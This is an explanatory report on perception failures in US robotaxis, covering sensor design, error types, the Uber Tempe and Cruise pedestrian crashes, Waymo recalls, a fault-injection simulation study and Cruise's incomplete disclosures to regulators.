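# Perception failures of robotaxis in cities, and how operators and regulators test for them

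## How a robotaxi perceives a street

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody driving it. The best-known US operators are Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet), Zoox (owned by Amazon) and Tesla. Customers order rides through a phone app in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and a growing number of other cities. The hardware and software that do all the driving, within conditions the operator sets, are called an automated driving system (ADS).

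Perception is the part of an ADS that turns sensor data into a description of what is around the car and where it is. Prediction then estimates what other road users will do next, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. Both rely on that description, so if it omits a pedestrian, even a good planner will not brake for them. How often such errors happen, and whether they are rare enough for public roads, became an urgent question in November 2026, when Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice in one day. Waymo cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

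### What the sensors measure

A camera captures colour and lettering, which makes it the main source for the state of a traffic signal or the wording of a temporary sign. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from the image. It loses detail in darkness and glare. Raindrops, road grime and ice can also obscure the lens. Waymo (2026) notes this problem in conventional cars, and its newest sensors have built-in cleaning systems.

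Lidar supplies its own light. It fires laser pulses and times their echoes, then calculates distance by multiplying the speed of light by half the delay. An echo from 40 metres away returns after about 270 billionths of a second. Many echoes form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional picture of surfaces. Waymo (2021) put the range of its lidar at up to 300 metres in any lighting, enough to detect a person a block away on an unlit street. Bad weather is harder for lidar than darkness. The company's 2026 post lists upgrades to handle rain, snow, heavy road spray and distortion near highly reflective signs, which suggests that lidar has trouble in these conditions.

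Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog, rain and snow far better than light. It measures distance from the echo and speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. Only motion toward or away from the sensor causes that shift, so a person walking straight across the road produces little of it. Radar also draws a coarser outline than lidar and cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Waymo adds microphones, mainly to detect sirens and locate them, often before an emergency vehicle comes into view.

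Each sensor is weak in different conditions, so engineers combine them, a technique known as sensor fusion. In an example from Waymo, a camera image contains what looks like a stop sign, but lidar shows that it is a flat reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus. Fusion is difficult when the sensors disagree, because the software must settle on one description of the scene.

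The newest Waymo cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). The older fifth-generation system, on Jaguar I-PACE cars, has 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. Waymo claims the newer system has better resolution and range with fewer parts. These are the manufacturer's own figures, and sensor range is little guide to how reliably the software recognises what the sensors pick up.

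### One pedestrian, from first echo to brakes

Suppose a woman steps out between two parked cars at night, 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 25 miles an hour, or about 11 metres a second. She is three metres from the car's path and, at an ordinary walking pace, will be in it in a little over two seconds. The car needs roughly 15 metres to stop. Braking takes about 9 of those (speed squared, divided by twice a firm deceleration of 7 metres per second squared), and the car covers the rest during half a second of computing and brake response. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how little time the car has for each step.

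An object may first appear in the sensor data as a small cluster of lidar points, a dark patch of pixels and a faint radar echo. In the detection step, software groups these signals and reports that something is there. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that does this in its cars by merging camera, lidar and radar data over time to produce objects and their attributes. Waymo tunes this component for speed. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gave the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car, and said that "milliseconds really matter". At 25 miles an hour, a car travels more than a metre during every tenth of a second of delay.

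Classification identifies what kind of object it is, such as a pedestrian or a post, which indicates whether it might move. Tracking then links detections over time. A single detection gives a pedestrian's position, while a series also gives speed and direction, including the sideways motion that radar barely registers.

Tracking must also account for objects while they are hidden from every sensor. In an example from Waymo, a car overtakes a slow truck and disappears behind it. The software keeps the hidden car in its model of the scene and accounts for it before a lane change. Where the sensors cannot reach at all, as on a blind bend, the robotaxi should slow down.

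Prediction extends the woman's track into the future, which gives the car more room to brake. If the software responded only once she stood in the car's path, the car would be about 16 metres away and would stop with about a metre to spare. If it forecasts half a second after she first appears that she will cross, the car still has 34 metres and can brake gently. Planning turns the forecast into a path and a speed, and the car brakes to follow them.

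In Waymo's system, a component called the "World Decoder" predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates candidate trajectories for the car. A separate layer of onboard software verifies those trajectories before the car follows them. This check is not wholly independent, because Waymo says the decoder also produces signals used in it. A person the system never detected could be missing from both the decoder's output and the check.

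Besides the fusion encoder's output, the decoder receives input from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. Waymo builds this model with Google's Gemini and uses it for rare scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. The company gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that looked only for free space would drive on, but the vision-language model can contribute a signal to turn round or take another route. The car runs compact "student" versions of these networks, which engineers train to reproduce the output of "teacher" models too large to run on board in real time.

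The division into separate steps is partly a simplification. Waymo trains its model as a whole, and the components exchange much of their information as embeddings, long lists of numbers whose use is learned in training and which engineers cannot read directly. The company also keeps an explicit representation of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which software and people can check. Even so, working out whether a mistake came from perception, prediction or planning can take considerable investigation, and outsiders seldom have the data for it.

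### Maps, and Tesla's different design

Waymo also prepares a detailed map of the streets where it operates. The car matches live sensor data against the map to fix its precise location, according to Automotive Dive. With the map, the software does not have to work out every kerb and lane afresh on each trip, and it can compare the street with the map when something has changed. The map cannot show anything that has appeared since it was made, such as the woman between the parked cars or the cones that a road crew set out an hour ago, so the perception system has to detect it.

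Unlike Waymo, Tesla relies mainly on cameras, without lidar or a proprietary high-definition map. The argument for this approach is largely about cost, since cameras are cheap and a system that needs no special map should be easier to move to a new city. Zoox, like Waymo, combines cameras with lidar and radar, but it designed its vehicle from scratch, without a steering wheel.

Waymo's and Tesla's software differ less than their sensors do. Understanding AI finds Waymo's vision-language approach very similar to Tesla's description of its own system, though Waymo's has an additional fusion module. The main question is whether a network can infer reliably enough from images alone what lidar measures directly. In 2021, Waymo cited American Automobile Association tests in which systems with only cameras and radar frequently failed to protect pedestrians in the dark. But Waymo has an interest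 in the matter, and the tests covered the systems of that time. The federal investigation of how Tesla's self-driving software copes with reduced visibility, mentioned in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, is more relevant.

The lack of a map may matter too. A passenger in Austin filmed a driverless Tesla as it crept forward, backed up, and then drove through a row of plastic posts around a kerb extension. Street View images show the posts in place since at least February 2024, and TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* suggests that mapping was more at fault than the sensors. This is a reasonable guess based on a video. A current map would have included the posts, but working cameras should also have detected them.

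### Where the cars may drive, and who helps them

Every robotaxi is limited to an operating domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and times in which the operator allows the ADS to drive. A perception system that is good enough for one domain may not be good enough for a wider one. At 65 miles an hour, on the same assumptions, the car that needed 15 metres to stop for the woman needs about 75, so its sensors and software have to recognise a hazard from much farther away.

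A robotaxi's operating domain can also shrink. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, suspended them for more than two months in 2026 and resumed them at the end of July. California then barred its driverless cars from freeways starting November 11, after what the state called "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped freeway service in its other markets.

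The order came from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to drive autonomous vehicles on the state's roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorises companies to carry passengers in them. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles vehicle safety defects, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently. By late November, NHTSA, the NTSB and the DMV were all handling matters involving Waymo, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

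When the software cannot resolve a situation inside its domain, it can call on remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere answer its queries or suggest a path but do not steer the car. Waymo's cars in California do this routinely. They made 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September 2026, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles, according to CPUC data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). A car may detect a blocked lane correctly and still need a person to choose the way round, so these stops should not all be counted as perception failures. Remote staff can do little for the woman between the parked cars, because two seconds is too short for anyone to look at a video feed and reply.

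### Fleets in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator, with 4,488 driverless vehicles in 15 cities. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* cites a company figure from earlier in 2026 of more than 500,000 paid rides a week. A large share of these rides are in California, where Hubbard puts Waymo's total at about 357,000 a week in September, its highest figure there. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles that quarter were driven without a passenger, but this hardly matters for perception because an empty car has to detect the same pedestrians.

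Waymo does not publish a breakdown of its fleet by city. A Bloomberg estimate from September, reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), puts over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, and as few as several dozen in some newer markets. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the company wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The first target looks out of reach based on the recall count.

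Waymo's safety page is the best source for distance. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. These five areas add up to the total, so it apparently excludes miles from newer markets such as Miami and Nashville.

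Zoox is far smaller. It has served the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas since 2025 and has carried more than a million riders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). In November 2026 it began offering rides in Santa Monica to employees and their friends and families. A July recall covered just over a hundred vehicles, which gives a rough idea of its fleet size.

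The size of Tesla's robotaxi operation is the hardest to determine. On November 26, the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale (2026) in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* reports that the register listed 734 of Tesla's Model Y cars a day earlier, and that the company's service operates in eight cities. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders.

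Tesla's driverless mileage is unclear. On December 2 the company claimed more than 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes trips with a human supervisor. On its second-quarter earnings call, Tesla had claimed a little over 380,000. Either its driverless mileage has grown extremely fast or the larger number counts something else. Tesla's first safety report lists 608,130 miles without a safety monitor in Dallas between January 22 and October 18. Even if all 10 million miles were driverless, Waymo's total would be about 27 times as large, so failures that occur once in several million miles will show up mostly in Waymo's record.

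## What counts as a perception failure

A perception failure is a difference between the street and the automated driving system's (ADS's) description of it that is large enough to change how the car should drive. A robotaxi that measures a parked van as ten centimetres too long has made an error too small to need investigation. The definition is hard to apply because prediction and planning can turn a small error into a crash or compensate for a large one, and a company may attribute a crash to a different component than an outsider would.

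### Kinds of error

Suppose a woman steps out from between parked cars. If the system does not report her, or reports her too late for the car to respond, that is a missed detection. If it reports her as the wrong kind of object, such as a post, that is a misclassification, and the system has her correct position but no basis for predicting that she will move. A false detection is a report of an obstacle that is absent or harmless, such as a cloud of steam that the software treats as solid.

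The system can also get an object's position or speed wrong. A sensor misaligned by one degree places a pedestrian 40 metres away about 70 centimetres to one side, which may be enough to confuse the kerb with the road. Lost tracking is a failure to link one detection with the next. The system may locate a pedestrian correctly at every instant but have no record of where she was a moment ago, so it cannot work out that she is walking toward the road.

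The system can also detect an object correctly but misinterpret it. For example, it might detect a person in the road but not recognize that they are a police officer ordering traffic to stop. People will disagree most about whether this category counts as a perception failure, because interpreting an object is close to deciding how to respond to it.

### Errors elsewhere in the system

In a prediction error, the software describes the scene correctly but wrongly forecasts what will happen next. For example, it might detect a pedestrian walking toward the road and wrongly forecast that she will stop at the kerb. In a planning error, the software has good information but selects a bad manoeuvre. Waymo's school-bus violations look like planning errors, since the cars detected the stopped bus and moved off anyway. A mapping error is a mistake or omission in the stored map. In a remote assistance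 error, a staff member gives the car a wrong answer, for example that a closed lane is open.

One way to separate perception failures from other failures is to imagine the same event, but with the car given a perfect description of the street. If the car would still have crashed with everything else unchanged, better perception alone would not have prevented it. A company with the sensor logs can try this in simulation, while outsiders usually have to reason from a few paragraphs in a public filing. The test can implicate several components at once, because a crash may happen only when more than one of them fails.

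### Uber's test car in Tempe

The best-documented case is from March 18, 2018, when a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental ADS was driving the car, a modified Volvo SUV, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

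| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other, meaning unknown (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
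| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

Radar detected her when the SUV was still more than 100 metres away, so this was not a missed detection. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. When it labelled her "other", it treated her as stationary. When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to build up a history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, rather than cross the road.

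Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly braking could build up. Within those limits, the SUV needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 miles an hour, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before reaching the pedestrian. At that moment, the software classified her as a bicycle moving along the next lane.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back its braking for one second. Uber called this feature "action suppression" and had added it because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so could prevent the crash, not if it could only reduce the force. So it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The SUV hit her at 39 miles an hour. One second of braking at Uber's limit takes about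 16 miles an hour off a car's speed.

Perception failed first, by misclassifying the pedestrian and losing her tracking history. The prediction software then forecast wrong paths from the unstable labels, and the planning software wasted most of the remaining time. Consistently classifying her as a pedestrian would probably have prevented the crash, because the software could forecast that someone it continuously identified as a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Keeping her tracking history when her label changed might have prevented it too. The NTSB instead gave the probable cause as the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

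After the crash, Uber made the system keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed action suppression. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018. The company reported that the new version identified the pedestrian at about 88 metres and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, and the result does not show which fix mattered because several things had changed at once. The NTSB's timeline also does not explain why the labels were so unstable. It attributes every label to radar or lidar and does not show what the cameras contributed.

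### Three collisions that the companies blamed on prediction

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the car, and that the car at first perceived both the front and rear sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

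Cruise described this as inaccurate prediction, and NHTSA (2023) repeated the description when it acknowledged the recall of 300 systems. But the system also misjudged whether the front of the bus was still moving at that moment, and estimating current motion is a job for tracking. Remembering hidden objects is normally useful, as with the car that disappears behind a truck. In this case, the system apparently gave more weight to its estimate of the front section, which was hidden from the sensors, than to sensor evidence from the rear section.

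Cruise did not report the speed that its system measured for the rear section, which would help to settle which component failed. If the system registered the slowdown promptly, prediction failed to use good data; otherwise, perception supplied bad data. Cruise also left out the speed of impact and gave no detail of how its update fixed the problem. It did disclose that a software release on January 12, ten weeks before the crash, had introduced the fault.

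Waymo's towed-pickup recall followed two collisions in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Human drivers might also misread such an odd sight, but they would do so independently, while cars that run the same software can be expected to make the same mistake.

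Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 systems, attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. NHTSA (2024) adopted that account. In a public post, Waymo (2024) also blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. The pickup was not traveling in the direction it faced, which is unusual for a vehicle.

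That explanation is compatible with two faults. Perception may have detected both vehicles correctly but missed that one was towing the other. Or perception may have reported the connection, and prediction failed to use it. Waymo entered "NR" ("not reported") in the form's field for the cause. Waymo also did not explain in the filing why the pickup's recent movement, which tracking should have recorded, did not correct the forecast.

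### A pole and a flooded road

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision. The pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

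Here Waymo named perception directly, along with the map, and it corrected the software and the map in all 672 systems. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) lists Waymo's collisions with poles and chains among missed detections. That label does not quite fit this pole, because the system had to detect an object before it could give it a damage score. More likely, the system misjudged how much damage hitting the object would do. Waymo did not define the damage score or explain why a utility pole received a low one, and the cause field again reads "NR", so it is hard to know which other solid objects the old software might have given low scores.

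A robotaxi can detect a hazard and still drive on, as Waymo's flood recall shows. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 systems.

The most natural reading is that planning failed, because the car had been warned about the water and slowing down was not enough. But the word "potentially" allows another reading, in which perception underestimated the depth or judged the road only slightly likely to be impassable, and the planner acted on a poor description. Waymo left the cause field blank and gave no depth estimate or level of confidence. The chronology does not mention whether the car asked remote staff for help, an obvious step when a car is unsure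 about a flooded lane.

The first remedy doesn't help identify which component failed, because it repaired neither. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood, which narrowed the operating domain. In a letter dated May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

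The wording of these filings is therefore weak evidence about which component failed. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars "did not recognize" ramp-closure signs. That could mean that the software missed the signs, or that it detected them but did not connect them with the closed road beyond.

### How long an error lasts

A perception system updates its description of the scene many times a second, and one bad update is usually harmless because tracking fills the gap. Errors become dangerous when they last. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels 1.1 metres during a missed frame of 0.1 seconds and 5.6 metres during a half-second delay. The longer delay adds more than 60 percent to the roughly 9 metres the car needs to stop when braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared.

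If a car has just enough room to stop by braking at once but starts braking late, it hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2*avt*), where *a* is the braking rate, *v* the initial speed and *t* the delay. A delay of 0.1 seconds gives an impact at about 9 miles an hour, and half a second gives about 20. Because impact speed rises with the square root of the delay, the first fraction of a second adds a disproportionate amount of speed. A car with 30 metres to spare can still stop comfortably after either delay.

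A count of missed frames is a poor measure of safety because it ignores when the misses occur. A system that misses a pedestrian in one frame out of twenty may drive well if the misses are scattered at random, but a system with the same error rate could kill her if they all come in a row as she steps into the road. The Tempe system detected the pedestrian for more than five seconds, but it kept changing her label and so could not make good use of the detections.

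### Injecting errors on purpose

Researchers can study these effects by corrupting the perception output in a simulator and watching what the car does. Nascimento and colleagues, mainly at the University of São Paulo, simulated a single intersection without traffic lights, where the car had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five vehicles. Those vehicles had the right of way and reached up to 54 kilometres an hour (34 miles an hour). Every run included ordinary sensor noise. The researchers then altered the information passing from perception to the control software.

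The study tested 200 combinations of error type, setting, probability and persistence, with about 50 runs each, and compared them with a baseline that had no injected errors. Discarding invalid runs left 18,356, of which 8,695 were baseline runs. About 1% of baseline runs ended in a collision. Injecting errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 overall, which at such low rates is close to multiplying the probability by the same factor. The effect varied considerably by error type.

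| Injected error | What the researchers did | Odds of collision, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Removed one crossing vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | Removed everything in a strip 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Rotated positions by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| Phantom object | Added a vehicle that did not exist | 2.23 |
| Delay | Held information back by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 |
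| Linear drift | Scaled vehicles' distances from the intersection up or down | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Missing information was worse than distorted information, but false detections also caused collisions, perhaps because a car that times its crossing around an imaginary vehicle may choose a worse gap. The ranking depends heavily on the setting. Rotating the scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Errors involving the first crossing vehicle multiplied the odds by 6.09, but errors involving the third reduced them to about a quarter of the baseline. The researchers attribute such differences to the layout of the intersection and the traffic. Their simulation also used a deliberately simple planner and included no pedestrians and no changing labels like those in Tempe.

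The probability and persistence of errors also affected the odds of a collision. At an error probability of 1 or 5 percent, the odds were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. They were 2.36 times the baseline at 10 percent and 8.53 times at 50 percent. Intermittent errors, which the simulator switched on or off at random in each cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds, multiplied the odds by 2.34. For "permanent" errors, the simulator made one random draw at the start, and any error it switched on lasted for the whole run. Permanent errors multiplied the odds by 3.86, even though most runs in that group contained no error.

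That last detail casts doubt on the study's other main result, that injected errors reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 metres to 7.02. In the "permanent" group the reduction was 1.73 metres, but at the probabilities used, only about 18 percent of those runs should have contained an error. To account for the whole reduction, the runs with errors would have had to come about 9.5 metres closer on average, more than the entire baseline distance. Something besides the injected errors probably differed between the baseline and the other runs. The collision figures are more believable, because rare errors left the odds of a collision roughly unchanged.

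The delay results are consistent with the braking calculation. Delaying information by 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Neither delay is a general safety limit, because this car began its approach 250 metres from the intersection and usually had time to adjust. A robotaxi can tolerate far less delay when a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead.

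## People who are missed, misread or seen too late

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The crash is unusually well documented. In January 2024, Cruise released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024). An attached technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, is partly redacted but gives the times of the car's detections and commands to fractions of a second.

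### The crash at 5th and Market

At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car, an adapted Chevrolet Bolt with no passenger, was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver waited in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off. On the far side, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver then fled.

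The Cruise car's perception had worked well until the Nissan hit the woman. One of its lidars had first detected her 38 seconds before the car reached her, and the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her since. It was also tracking the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for the two were consistent with a collision. But the planning software considered only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, not what would happen if the Nissan hit her.

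So the Cruise car kept going, speeding up slightly from 17.6 miles an hour when the Nissan struck the woman to 19.1 just before it braked. The two impacts were 2.9 seconds apart. She spent more than half of that time on the Nissan's hood and roof, and landed face down in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact, and by then it was also registering an unknown object and occupied space ahead. It sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before impact, which slowed the car by only half a mile an hour before it hit her.

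Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision. The conclusion about human drivers is better supported. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which left 2.1 seconds to react after the Nissan struck her. Exponent estimates that a typical driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so most drivers would have braked too late. It estimates 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected hazard, so a driver already worried about a woman standing in the road might have stopped in time.

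The conclusion about the Cruise car is harder to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of two seconds. That is a long time for a computer, so a car designed to brake as soon as another vehicle hits someone in the next lane should have stopped with room to spare. Exponent did say that the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane was a contributing factor. But Cruise redacted much of the surrounding analysis, so outsiders can't check why Exponent was so cautious about whether the car could have stopped.

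### Why the car moved again

When Cruise's software detected an impact, it estimated which side of the car had been hit and used this to choose how to stop. It inferred the side from lidar tracking data recorded just before impact. By then the woman was lying almost entirely out of the lidars' view, and they could detect only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side collision the software chose to pull over in the outermost lane.

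The car's left front wheel ran over her about a quarter of a second after first contact. The car stopped 1.8 seconds after contact, stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 miles an hour with her underneath. It did not need to pull over, because it was already in the outermost lane. The stored map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop.

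The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, not because it had recognised a person. The software responded to the mismatch as it would to a mechanical fault, by stopping immediately. The car came to rest almost nine seconds after it first touched her. Throughout that time her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

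The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian because its software had her position wrong, not because it misclassified her. After a collision, the software treated any object that was not a vehicle or something similarly large as a vulnerable person, so an "unknown" object got the same response as a pedestrian. With the right position, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Correct map data might also have kept it still. Exponent added that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The car may therefore have done no worse than most drivers in the first collision, but it did much worse afterwards.

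Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) criticised the heavy redactions and noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent also relied on data that Cruise supplied. This is a good reason to be wary of Exponent's view that the first impact was hard to avoid, since that view helped Cruise. Exponent's account of the dragging is more believable because it is so damaging to Cruise, which paid for it.

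### What Cruise showed regulators

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car for the whole crash and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed otherwise, and its executives spent much of the night trying to correct the story. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues on internal chat that the car had moved again with the woman underneath. By 6:28 a.m. staff had a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise's first meetings with officials that morning.

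Notes from a preparatory meeting record that a Cruise lawyer considered the second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". But the company planned to play the 45-second video, say nothing about the dragging and wait for questions. The table summarises Quinn Emanuel's account of what happened.

| Officials | What they saw | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, October 3, 10:30 a.m. | A video that kept freezing or blacking out; Cruise sent the full copy at 1:40 p.m. | Nothing in the meeting |
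| California DMV, October 3, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed; Cruise supplied the full copy ten days later | Nothing in the meeting |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials, October 3, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times | Confirmed it when they asked |
| CPUC, October 3, by phone | No video; Cruise supplied the full copy on October 19 | Nothing on the call; the written reply of October 19 described the pullover but not the dragging |

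The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees in that meeting who remembered which video they played said they had shown the full one over a poor connection, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played the full video, but considered the dispute irrelevant because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging. The CPUC and Cruise also disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video during their call.

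The bad connection mattered. When the video played properly in the meeting with city officials, they soon asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath. Two Cruise employees at the meeting had never seen the full video and were shocked when the car set off again. Cruise knew that its earlier presentations had gone badly, but it did not call NHTSA or the DMV back to explain what they might have missed.

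A bad connection can't excuse Cruise's omission of the dragging from its first two written reports to NHTSA. The agency's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and asks them to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first report on October 3. Company policy required approval from a deputy general counsel, who had discussed the dragging that morning. In the second report, on October 10, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It added the dragging only in its third report, on November 3, after General Motors pressed it to.

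Cruise gave journalists an even less complete account. It prepared a background statement saying the car had stopped immediately after impact. Its communications staff did not know this was false when they wrote it, but the company kept sharing inaccurate background points and an incomplete video well into the afternoon of October 3.

### Suspension and penalties

On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV said the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, which the DMV learned of from another agency. NHTSA had opened an investigation on October 16 into this crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise paused driverless operations in every city and, in November, recalled 950 systems for a software update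 that it said would have kept the car stationary.

The financial penalties were small for a company owned largely by General Motors. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million in a consent order with NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports. The order also required Cruise to report regularly on its operations and meet with the agency every quarter, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. In January, it had offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle claims that it had withheld information.

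In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco criminally charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on prosecuting as long as the company keeps to agreed terms. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise admitted submitting the false report to influence the investigation.

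Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The two findings are hard to reconcile, although Quinn Emanuel focused on the meetings and the criminal charge concerned a written record. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, interviewed no regulators and described its review as unfinished. Cruise's later admission is stronger evidence, at least about the written record.

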